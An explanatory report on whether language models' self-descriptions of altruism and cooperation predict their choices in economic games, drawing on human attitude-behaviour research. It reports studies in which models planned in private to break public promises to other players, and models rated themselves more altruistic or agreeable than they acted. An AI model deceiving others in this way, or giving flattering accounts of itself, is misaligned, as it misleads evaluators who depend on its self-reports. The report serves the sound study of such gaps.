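# What Language Models Say About Cooperation and How They Play Games

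## What models say and what they do in games

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about their own character and play the simple games for points that economists use to study cooperation. Their answers don't always match their behavior. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested 24 models. One of them, xAI's grok-4-fast, scored 89 percent on a questionnaire about its own altruism but picked the unselfish option in only 56 percent of two-way choices framed as advice to a friend.

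This matters partly because people have reason to rely on the answers. Asking a model what it would do takes less work than observing what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model may encounter once people use it, so developers may want to fall back on the model's own account of what it would do. How far they can trust that account depends a lot on which statement they compare with which behavior.

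### The games and what cooperation costs

Most of the behavior in question comes from social dilemmas. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to "defect", the usual word for not cooperating. The option a player picks is its move, and the two moves together fix the points:

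| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for them | 0 for you, 5 for them |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 for you, 1 for them |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating lowers your score by 2. If they defect, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating lowers your score by 1. You score more by defecting in either case, but if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating. Your cooperation also raises the other player's score by more than it lowers yours, adding 3 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect.

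*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) presented a game with these payoffs to 25 models as a short text. The two options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that a loaded word like "cooperate" couldn't influence the choice. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-round experiments, which would rank them near the middle of the 25 models.

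That human figure is only a loose comparison because Affonso's models played ten rounds. A player who defects in round 3 may face retaliation in round 4, so cooperating early can be in a player's own interest. The losses from cooperating calculated above apply cleanly only to a one-round game or to the last round of a longer one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1 and never in round 10, a drop that an overall cooperation rate doesn't show. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a one-round version, where cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. All six models tested defected every time.

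The public goods game extends the same problem to a group. In the version that Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave to models, four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the 100 or puts it into a common pot. The experimenters double whatever is in the pot and split it evenly among all four players, including the ones who put nothing in. A player's final score then depends on how many of the other three contribute:

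| Others who contribute | You contribute | You keep your points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, contributing leaves you 50 points worse off, because your 100 points become 200 in the pot and you get back only a quarter of that. Each of the other three players gains 50. Everybody leaves with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. The game remains a dilemma as long as the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, the pot would shrink, and above 4, you would gain by contributing.

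In the dictator game, one player has 100 points, the partner has none, and the first player decides how many to hand over. The partner receives one point for each point given, so the total stays at 100. Li and Shirado count this among their cooperation games, but strictly speaking it isn't a social dilemma, because the partner has no move to make. The first player has nobody to trust, and there is no joint gain to miss out on. The game measures willingness to give something up for somebody else, which "generosity" describes better than "cooperation".

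Because a sacrifice helps others more in some games than in others, it is risky to describe how cooperative a model is without naming the game. Giving up 50 points gives the partner 50 in the dictator game, but it gives the rest of the group 150 in Li and Shirado's public goods game. A player could sensibly refuse to give in the first game and agree to in the second. The points are also just numbers in a prompt, and they may not be stakes for a language model at all.

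### Four kinds of statement

The statements differ from one another at least as much as the games do. A questionnaire answer gives a stated attitude, meaning what a model says about its own values or tendencies. In Andric's questionnaire, the model rates 15 items from 1 to 7. One item is about whether helping others without any direct benefit to itself is a guiding principle behind its responses. Three items are worded so that agreement indicates less altruism, to catch models that agree with everything. Andric averages the ratings and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100 percent. The 89 percent for grok-4-fast therefore means an average rating of about 6.4 out of 7, not a claim that it would act altruistically 89 percent of the time.

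Questionnaires can be broad or narrow. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, contrast an item from a standard personality test, "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with one about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. The second item describes the behavior the researchers then measure, so an answer to it is already partly a prediction of that behavior.

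A self-prediction is a model's forecast of what it would do in a described situation. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, ask a model how often it would abandon a correct answer on some school subject when the user pushes back, then compare the forecast with how often it does. A forecast of 0 percent is easier to refute than a self-rating of 6 out of 7 for helpfulness.

A described strategy is a rule for a whole game, such as "cooperate first, then copy whatever the other player did last". In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote strategies in plain language for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Python versions of those strategies then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. This is a good way to measure how well the strategies do, but it can't show whether a model would follow its own strategy, because the model never plays. To test that, the same model has to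 choose its own moves round by round.

The last kind is the announcement (also called a promise), a public, non-binding statement of the move a player is about to make. Unlike the others, an announcement has an audience with something to win or lose, so a player can have good reasons to announce one move and make another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model first stated a private plan, then made a public announcement, then moved. When models deviated from their announcements, they had usually planned to do so in private, over 90 percent of the time in the conditions with the most deception. A broken promise is therefore weak evidence that a model can't predict itself, because the private plan was often an accurate forecast of the move.

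It also matters who made the promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier paper from the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models deviated from public announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements so that every model would face identical situations. This tests whether a model honors a commitment somebody else made in its name, which is a bit different from keeping its own word.

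Models that do make their own promises can also be hard to predict from one setting to another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen contributed nothing in a group game when the players could not communicate, but it kept most of the promises it made elsewhere in the experiments. It broke 13.3 percent of its 143 explicit promises, by far the worst record of any model in the study.

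### How training shapes the answers

These statements are not neutral, because a model's training makes it likely to describe itself as helpful and kind. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then use alignment training to make it helpful, harmless and responsive to instructions, usually in part by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after alignment training. The trained versions reported more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism, and their answers varied less on most traits, although not on agreeableness. The paper gives the sizes of these shifts in standard deviations, but it seems to take them from the coefficients of a logistic regression, which are on a different scale, so the directions of the shifts are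 more reliable than their sizes. The trained versions' answers were poor predictors of how the models behaved in other tasks.

One possible explanation, which Andric raises, is that training rewards a model for expressing prosocial values but not for acting on them. This is plausible but unproven. Models' moves also change between versions, sometimes sharply. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. If these models had all described themselves in equally warm terms, their descriptions would not have reflected this drop.

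### Level gap, rank agreement and tracking

A study can test in at least three ways whether models do what they say, and the results can conflict.

The level gap is the average difference between how cooperative a model says it is and how cooperatively it acts. Rank agreement is the extent to which the models that claim more cooperation are the ones that cooperate more. To see how these come apart, take two groups of three models. All the numbers here are invented:

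| Invented model | Claimed cooperation | Actual cooperation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| B | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| C | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| D | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| E | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| F | 40% | 60% | −20 |

Models A, B and C have a level gap of 20 points and perfect rank agreement. Each overstates its cooperation by the same amount, so subtracting 20 points from its claim gives its actual behavior. Models D, E and F have an average gap of zero and exactly reversed ranks. They show no overall bias in describing themselves, but only because D and F are each off by 20 points in opposite directions. Anyone who picked model D because it claims the most cooperation would get the least cooperative of the three.

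The two measures also require different things of the data. A level gap is meaningful only if both numbers are on the same scale. Grok-4-fast's 89 and 56 percent both range from 0 to 100, but one is an average level of agreement and the other is a frequency, so the 33-point gap is harder to interpret than a gap between a forecast and a frequency would be. Rank agreement uses only the order of the models, but the models have to differ from each other. If alignment training leads them all to describe themselves in nearly the same flattering way, the order of their claims will be mostly noise.

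Tracking is the extent to which a single model's statements rise and fall with its own behavior across situations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model predicts it will cooperate 90, 60 and 30 percent of the time in three games and actually cooperates 60, 30 and 0 percent of the time. Its predictions are 30 points too high in each game, but they track its behavior perfectly. Another model predicts 50 percent in all three games and cooperates 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Its level gap is zero, but its predictions contain no information about which game it will cooperate in least.

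Blandfort and Pawar score tracking and level separately. They measure tracking as the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, and level as the average of the predicted rate minus the measured rate. A negative level means understatement. In their data, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made a constant forecast, predicting that it would give in to pushback 0 percent of the time in every subject. A correlation with a constant is undefined, and they score it as zero.

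Even if each model correctly predicts which games make it more selfish, the ranking of models by predicted cooperation may not match their ranking by actual cooperation. Of two such models, the one that predicts less cooperation could cooperate more.

The measured match between what a model says and what it does can also depend on whether its earlier answers are still in the conversation. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, Kocielnik and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.40 between stated intentions or attitudes and behavior across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. When they put the two in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. A model that has just read its own promise to be careful may be staying consistent with that text, which is rarely present in ordinary use.

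## How well people's attitudes predict their behavior

Psychologists have known about a mismatch like this in people since the 1930s. In 1931 the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with two Chinese students, a trip retold as a comic strip in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017). Prejudice against Asians was common, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the students away regularly. Only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all 251 to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 said no.

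LaPiere's study, published in 1934, has some obvious weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. LaPiere was traveling with them, and the presence of a white professor may have made the staff more welcoming. Only about half of the establishments replied. The letter also asked about a whole category of people, whom the reader had to imagine, while the staff had dealt with two particular guests in person. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) credits him with measuring real incidents outside the laboratory, but adds that nobody could replicate the study today. This is presumably because a hotel that refused guests in writing would now be admitting to breaking the law.

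The level gap is enormous, since establishments refused in 92 percent of their replies but in less than 1 percent of the visits. We can learn almost nothing about rank agreement from these data, because nearly every establishment served the couple and behavior hardly varied. LaPiere's study is famous as the start of research on attitudes, but it measured the level gap, while most later research measures correlations, the human counterpart of rank agreement.

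People usually cite LaPiere for showing that attitudes and behavior diverge. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this is a misreading. LaPiere took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so a hotel that served the couple had shown its attitude by serving them. On this view, the hotels were consistent and the questionnaire had failed to measure their attitudes. The psychologist Donald Campbell also denied that the hotels were inconsistent, but on the grounds that it is easier to refuse somebody by letter than face to face.

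### From Wicker's review to the meta-analyses

By the end of the 1960s there was much more evidence, and most of it suggested that attitudes predicted behavior poorly. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that compared people's attitudes with their behavior, on subjects from ethnic prejudice to jobs and breastfeeding. A few of the correlations were as high as 0.60, but most were low and some were close to zero. Wicker concluded that attitudes had little or no connection with what people did.

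Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, show that he was too pessimistic. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behavior. *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (Wallace, 1993) covered 240 studies from 1937 onward and found an average of 0.42 for the published ones. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* pooled 1,001 results and found an average of 0.41. This agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks, because the three analyses probably share many studies.

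A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If measures of attitude and behavior both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.38, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the more favorable attitude will also do more of the behavior about 62 percent of the time. A coin flip would pick the right person 50 percent of the time. Attitudes therefore help predict behavior, but the predictions would still be wrong for many people.

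The correlation also varies widely with the kind of attitude. Kraus found stronger correlations for attitudes that people held with certainty, that stayed stable, that came to mind easily or that grew out of direct experience. On average, these effects were about as large as the difference between a correlation of 0.20 and one of 0.53. Kraus also notes that correlations were higher when people reported their own behavior. Those studies compare one statement with another, and people like to give consistent answers, so the average of 0.38 is probably somewhat too high for observed behavior.

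Cooperation seems to be one of the harder behaviors to predict from attitudes. Wallace found that attitudes predict whether people help or harm somebody less well than whether they approach or avoid something. Attitudes also matter less when people are under social pressure. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, the correlation between attitudes and behavior fell from 0.41 to 0.30 when the behavior was unusually difficult and social pressure to perform it was unusually strong.

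### Matching the question to the act

Wicker's review drew partly on an earlier comparison, across 15 studies, of employees' attitudes toward their work with their employers' ratings of their performance. Some of the low correlations in the review arose because liking a job is different from having a favorable attitude toward working hard at it, since someone can like a job for being easy.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, turned this point into a general principle. An act has a target, an action, a context and a time, and an attitude question can specify any of these or leave them open. After reviewing the available research, they concluded that attitudes predict behavior strongly only when the two match closely on at least the target and the action. Suppose an experimenter wants to predict whether someone will contribute to the pot in a public goods game. Here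 are three questions the experimenter could ask:

| Question | Target | Action | Context | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you care about other people? | anyone | none in particular | any | any |
| Do you usually contribute to group projects? | your own groups | contributing | any project | usually |
| How do you feel about putting your 100 points into this pot? | these three players | contributing 100 points | this game | this round |

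The question about caring for other people doesn't specify anything about the contribution, so Ajzen and Fishbein would expect it to predict the contribution poorly. The question about this pot matches the contribution on all four elements. The question in LaPiere's letter had the same action as the staff's behavior, accepting guests, but a different target. He asked about a "race", whereas the staff had met two polite students.

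Matching the question closely to the behavior makes the answer less useful for predicting anything else. Asking people about one pot in one round is almost asking them to predict their own behavior, and most people who hand out questionnaires want to learn something broader.

According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a review of this research, general attitudes correlate well with patterns of behavior but not with specific acts. A single act depends on a person's general tendency and on many chance factors, such as their mood or how they understood the instructions. Averaging over many acts partly cancels out these chance factors, so the average reflects the tendency more closely than a single act does.

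The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Call the correlation between the attitude and a single act r, and the average correlation between one act and another c. If the attitude predicts each act equally well, then

correlation with the average of n acts = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

Suppose r and c are both 0.20. The attitude then correlates 0.20 with one act, 0.33 with the average of five acts, and 0.41 with the average of twenty. Adding more acts can't raise the correlation above 0.45. The people and the questionnaire are the same throughout, so a weak correlation with a single choice can't show that a questionnaire fails to measure a general tendency.

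The gain shrinks as c rises. If the acts are all nearly the same, a second adds little to the first, so it helps to observe people in varied situations.

### Trust questions and trust games

Economists ran into the same problem when they started checking survey answers against games played for money. In the trust game, one player decides how much of an endowment to send to a partner. The experimenters multiply that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

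*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) combined a survey of Harvard undergraduates with two experiments. Standard survey questions about trust, such as whether most people can be trusted, predicted trustworthy behavior much better than they predicted trusting behavior, such as sending money. Whether the students had done trusting things in the past was a better predictor of trusting behavior. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, because a past act of trust is closer to sending money than an opinion about humanity is. The working-paper version, *What is Social Capital?*, adds that some students were persistently more trusting than others but didn't describe themselves that way in the survey.

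It is unclear how far this result generalizes. Weber, McEvily and Radzevick list two later studies that also found little relation between trust attitudes and behavior in such games. But Fehr and colleagues found roughly the reverse of the Harvard result in a large sample of German households, where survey measures predicted sending but not returning. Critics have also pointed out that some of the early studies relied on a single question to measure trust, which is crude.

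The best available evidence is *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), a meta-analysis of 770 studies that related 51 personality traits to behavior in six economic games. People who scored higher on trust sent more in trust games (a correlation of 0.16 over 44 samples) and returned more (0.11 over 27 samples). The pattern at Harvard therefore doesn't seem to be the general rule, though both correlations are small. Trust scores also had a correlation of 0.13 with giving in the dictator game, where giving requires no trust, which suggests that the questions measure general goodwill as well as trust.

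### Personality and cooperation

Thielmann and colleagues' results for other traits are the closest human counterpart to comparing a model's questionnaire scores with its moves. These are some of the traits that sound most relevant to cooperation. The corrected column adjusts for unreliable measurement:

| Trait | Samples | Correlation with prosocial behavior | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 248 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
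| Guilt proneness | 24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Honesty-humility | 80 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Concern for others | 49 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Empathy | 48 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Altruism | 31 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 128 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Honesty-humility is a broad trait that includes fairness and lack of greed. Self-described altruism has a correlation of only 0.11 with behavior, so guessing that the person who reports more altruism will act more prosocially is right for 53 or 54 percent of random pairs, barely better than chance. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Kline, Bankert and colleagues, 2019), a much smaller meta-analysis of 15 studies, also found that agreeable people act more prosocially.

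Social value orientation, the weight people put on someone else's outcome compared with their own, predicts behavior best. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between hypothetical ways of dividing points, such as 50 for each of two people or 60 for themselves and 20 for the other. This is already a sort of dictator game, and Thielmann and colleagues attribute part of the strong correlation to that similarity. The figures for altruism and agreeableness are a better guide to how well self-descriptions predict behavior, because the correlation for social value orientation is between two sets of choices.

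An earlier meta-analysis, *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009), found an overall correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation, but the correlation was 0.39 in studies that didn't pay participants for their choices and 0.23 in studies that did. This suggested that the relation depended partly on cooperation costing participants nothing. Thielmann and colleagues, who include Balliet, found about the same correlations with and without payment for social value orientation and nearly all the other traits. The newer result is probably more trustworthy, because it draws on 222 samples for social value orientation and controls for the type of game, the group size and whether the players met repeatedly.

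How well attitudes predict behavior depends more on the game than on payment. The correlation for social value orientation was 0.40 for the player who returns money in a trust game and 0.28 in social dilemmas, but −0.03 for the responder in an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes a split and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. The responder has no opportunity to exploit anyone, so concern for others has little chance to affect the decision. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait affects behavior only when the situation allows it to be expressed, and the results mostly fit, at least for traits related to concern for others.

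They also found that these prosocial traits predicted behavior better in games where the players' interests conflicted more sharply. This suggests that claims of kindness aren't just talk, since we would expect empty claims to stop predicting behavior once being kind meant giving up a lot. The result doesn't contradict the finding that difficulty weakens the effect of attitudes, because in a game either option takes one click, even if one leaves the player with less.

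People's behavior in one game only moderately predicts their behavior in another. Behavior in the same game is fairly stable over time, with correlations of around 0.70 to 0.80 between occasions, but Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between different games at around 0.40. It seems unreasonable to expect a questionnaire to predict behavior in a game better than behavior in another game does.

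These figures also show that a study of cooperation would gain more from averaging different games than from averaging repeated plays of one game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. If honesty-humility, with its uncorrected correlation of 0.17, predicts every game equally well, averaging ten plays of the same game would raise the correlation to about 0.19, using the formula above with a c of 0.75. Averaging ten different games would raise it to about 0.25.

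Another way to improve prediction is to start from the behavior and look for questions that predict it. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, did this for risk aversion, patience, trust, altruism and reciprocity (the tendency to return favors and punish unfairness). Survey questions are cheaper than incentivized experiments, but hypothetical answers may add errors of their own, so they selected survey items by how well they predicted choices in incentivized experiments. This is a sensible way to build a questionnaire, but the items that do best in one sample do so partly by luck, so their correlations will usually be somewhat lower in a new sample. The method also assumes that the choices in the experiments are the right thing to predict.

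### Games as predictors of life outside the laboratory

The assumption that laboratory games reveal something about how people treat each other elsewhere is weaker than it sounds. It is also the main reason to care how people divide money in a laboratory.

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared participants' behavior in a variety of games with the same participants' behavior in several social situations in the field and their reports of their past behavior. Behavior in the games explained neither well. The published version also includes a meta-analysis of earlier attempts at this comparison.

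The specificity principle would predict some of this. A single game and a single act of helping in the field are both very specific acts, and there's little reason to expect two such acts with different targets and contexts to match closely. Participants may also have reported their past inaccurately, but that can't explain the poor results for the field behaviors, which didn't depend on memory.

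Questionnaires can even predict what people do elsewhere better than behavioral tasks do. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, in French schools in low-income areas, questionnaires predicted outcomes related to these skills better than a behavioral task did. The highest correlations came from a questionnaire that teachers filled in about their students, which researchers had expected to be the worst method. The study didn't use economic games, and the result may not hold in better-off schools. Still, it's a reason not to assume that an artificial task shows how people really behave and that a questionnaire can at best approximate it.

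This makes a gap between statements and moves harder to interpret. If a person claims to be generous and then keeps everything in a dictator game, the claim might be false, or it might be true of how they treat their friends and neighbors, while the game measures something narrower.

### What unreliable measures hide

There is also a purely statistical reason for weak correlations. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) report that questionnaires and behavioral tasks often correlate weakly even when they are meant to measure the same trait. For self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, the average correlations range from 0 to 0.20. They attribute this partly to the poor reliability of many tasks.

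A reliable measure gives a person about the same score each time. More exactly, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Random error can't correlate with anything, so the more of it there is in either measure, the lower the correlation a researcher will observe:

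observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between an attitude and a behavior is 0.5, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.32, which is 0.5 times the square root of 0.6 × 0.7. A researcher who ignores reliability would report a much weaker relation than the real one. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* discarded part of a real dataset to make its measures less reliable, and the observed correlations tended to fall below the true ones.

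Dang and colleagues explain why tasks in particular have this problem. Psychologists developed many of them to produce an effect in nearly everyone. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the color in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone is slower when the word GREEN appears in red. This makes the experiment consistent, but if everyone slows down by about the same amount, the variance between people is small and the task is bad at telling one person from another. Using more trials helps because it reduces the error variance, but researchers rarely do this.

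Unreliable measurement probably explains little of the weak relation between personality and cooperation. Judging by the reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.80 above, economic games are more reliable than many laboratory tasks. If we assume a reliability of 0.80 for the questionnaire and 0.75 for the game, dividing the uncorrected correlation of 0.11 for altruism by the square root of their product gives a true correlation of 0.14. The same correction raises the correlation for honesty-humility from 0.17 to 0.22. Even for cognitive tasks, where reliability is a bigger problem, *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* concludes that unreliable measurement can't be the only explanation for low correlations between two measures from the same task. Correcting for it raised those correlations from about 0.3 to about 0.5.

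Dang and colleagues don't claim that this is the full explanation either, since some tasks are reliable and still have little relation to questionnaires. They suggest that the two measure different things. A task records a response to an unusual stimulus in a highly structured situation, while a questionnaire asks people to look back over a variety of situations in ordinary life. Tasks also tend to measure the best that people can do, while questionnaires tend to measure what they usually do. For example, people with manipulative or callous personalities do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy, but describe themselves as much less empathetic. They seem to be able to empathize but mostly don't bother to, in which case both measures are right.

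An unreliable task can still be useful for following one person over time. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which people repeatedly did a Go/No-go task, which required them to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Differences between people on the task did not predict who snacked more, but changes in one person's performance predicted how much that person snacked in the following hour. In the terms this report uses for models, the task showed tracking without rank agreement.

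With language models, a researcher can reduce the error variance that attenuates correlations to almost nothing by putting the same game to a model hundreds of times in fresh conversations, which nobody could do with a person. But reliability also depends on how much the models differ from one another, and too little variation is harder to fix. If every model defects, as in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round game, no questionnaire can predict which of them will cooperate more, however honest the answers are.

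## Questionnaire scores compared with choices

Andric's comparison of models' questionnaire scores with their choices is probably the broadest. The 24 models averaged 77.5 percent on the altruism questionnaire and picked the altruistic option in 65.6 percent of the choices, a gap of 11.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.1 to 16.7). Agreement between the models' rankings on the two measures was modest and very uncertain. The correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its rate of altruistic choices was 0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66.

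The choices came from 17 short scenarios. One asked whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it. Another asked whether a friend with a free Saturday should relax or help a neighbor move. Other scenarios involved sharing a useful insight with a rival for a promotion, swimming out to a drowning stranger, and splitting $10 anonymously. The model could answer only A or B, and each scenario came up three times.

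In a pilot, the scenarios had a third, balanced option, and every model chose it every time. Andric removed it because models can't be compared on a score that never varies. This was a reasonable fix, but it changes what the 65.6 percent means. The models' clearest preference in the study was for compromise, and the final version mostly doesn't let them express it. In the $10 scenario, the even split counts as the altruistic choice, so a model that likes compromise is scored as altruistic. In the $100 scenario, the same model has to pick between two extremes that it would have avoided in the pilot.

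The pilot could also have reversed the main result. If compromise counts as altruistic, the models in the pilot behaved altruistically 100 percent of the time, so a questionnaire score of 77.5 percent would have understated their altruism.

### What the 12 points measure

The 77.5 percent is a rescaled average rating of 5.65 out of 7, so, like grok-4-fast's 89 percent, it isn't a forecast of how often the models will choose altruistically. One item is about whether it is often appropriate for people to accept noticeable costs to help others a lot. A model that agrees completely scores 100 percent on that item, but "often" could easily mean 60 percent of the time, and the model could choose the altruistic option that often without contradicting itself.

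The choice rate is just as arbitrary, because it depends on how demanding the scenarios are. If the friend could donate $20 instead of the full $100, more models would probably recommend donating, and the gap would shrink or change sign even with the same models. The confidence interval describes only how much the average gap might vary with a different sample of models, given the same items and scenarios.

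Andric calls the difference for a single model its "calibration gap" and recommends that alignment evaluations report it routinely. A model within 5 points counts as well calibrated, and one more than 15 points off as severely miscalibrated. By the 5-point threshold, Andric classifies 18 of the 24 models as overconfident, five as well calibrated and one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as underconfident.

These thresholds are too fine for the data. Each of the 17 scenarios is worth about 6 points, so a model that changes its answer to one scenario can move to another category. Most of the published rates are exact multiples of 1/48, which suggests that one scenario is missing from most models' scores. Andric recommends that evaluators ask models to predict their own behavior in the domain being tested, which would put the predictions and the behavior on the same scale, but the study's own altruism questionnaire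 doesn't do this.

Another objection is that the choices were hypothetical and framed as advice to a friend. Andric used this framing to stop models from hedging, and acknowledges that it measures whether they recommend altruism to others. The model gives up nothing whichever option it recommends. Some of the "selfish" answers may not be selfish, since a model could advise a friend to wait for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger out of concern for the friend's life.

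However, the framing mostly matches the questionnaire, since ten of the 15 items are also about advice, such as whether the model usually encourages users to do small favors. By Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, this match should make the questionnaire a better predictor. But neither half of the study involves a sacrifice by the model, so it tests whether models recommend altruism as much as they claim to, which is a different question from whether they would cooperate in a game.

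### Too few models, and too much alike

Andric concludes that what models say about their values does not predict what they will do. This is too strong, and Andric warns elsewhere in the paper that the data can't show that the two are unrelated. The estimate of 0.36 is close to the average of 0.38 that Kraus found between people's attitudes and their later behavior, and about three times the 0.11 that Thielmann and colleagues found for people's self-described altruism. The questionnaire might predict models' behavior as well as questionnaires predict people's, but the interval includes zero, so it might not predict it at all.

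If the true correlation were 0.36, a study of 24 models would get a statistically significant result only about 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would require about 58 models. If the true correlation were 0.11, the same 80 percent chance would require about 650, and there aren't that many distinct frontier models to test.

Even 24 is too high a count of independent cases, because the models are related. Seven come from OpenAI, including large and small versions of the same model, and a quirk in how a company trains its models may affect all of them. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independent cases, so the interval is probably too narrow.

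Single models also have a lot of influence. Leaving out OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has low scores on both measures, lowers the correlation to 0.24. Leaving out grok-4-fast raises it to 0.44. Another part of Andric's study shows how unstable such numbers can be. The models also sorted words like "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest, a task adapted from a test of unconscious attitudes in people. In a pilot with eight models, the correlation between this task and altruistic behavior was −0.63. With 24 models it was +0.22. (The task mostly checks whether a model knows what the words mean, so it would be surprising if it predicted much.)

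A further problem is restricted range. Twenty of the 24 questionnaire scores lie between 70 and 92 percent, and when models make nearly the same claim, even an accurate questionnaire will have a weak correlation with behavior. Suppose the correlation is r in a varied group of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread in its claims. If the underlying relation is the same straight line with the same scatter around it, then

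correlation in the narrower group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Halving the spread of questionnaire scores lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.28. Unreliable measurement is a separate problem, and it weakens correlations even in a varied group. In Andric's data, over half of the variance in questionnaire scores comes from two models, Llama 3.1 8B (which scored 45 percent) and gpt-oss-120b (57 percent). Without them, little variation would remain for predicting behavior.

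What survives all this is a comparison between models that doesn't require claims and choices to be on the same scale:

| Model | Questionnaire score | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| IBM Granite 4.0 Micro | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.0% | 72.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% |

GPT-5 Mini and Mistral Nemo have about the same self-reported altruism scores, but their choices differ by 25 points. Grok-4-fast has the second-highest questionnaire score of all 24 models and the fourth-lowest rate of altruistic choices. Even if questionnaire scores and choices are correlated, someone who picked a model by its score could easily end up with one of the least altruistic.

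### Using people as the yardstick

One way around the arbitrary scale is to give people the same questionnaire and tasks as the models. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 models and up to 94 Chinese participants. Both groups completed a standard personality questionnaire and made decisions in 11 short scenarios, usually by choosing a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explaining the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scored each decision and explanation from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted these scores to the scale of the human questionnaire results by matching each score's rank to the same rank among people.

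The averages for agreeableness, the trait closest to cooperation, are:

| | Self-rating | Score from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.59 | 3.50 |
| 14 models | 4.12 | 3.51 |

The models acted about as agreeably as people but described themselves as considerably more agreeable. Eleven of the 14 rated themselves as more agreeable than they acted. The small gap for people is expected, since the conversion is designed to make the distributions of their self-ratings and decisions match. But it provides a meaningful zero point, which Andric's study lacks, so this is better evidence that models overstate how agreeable they are.

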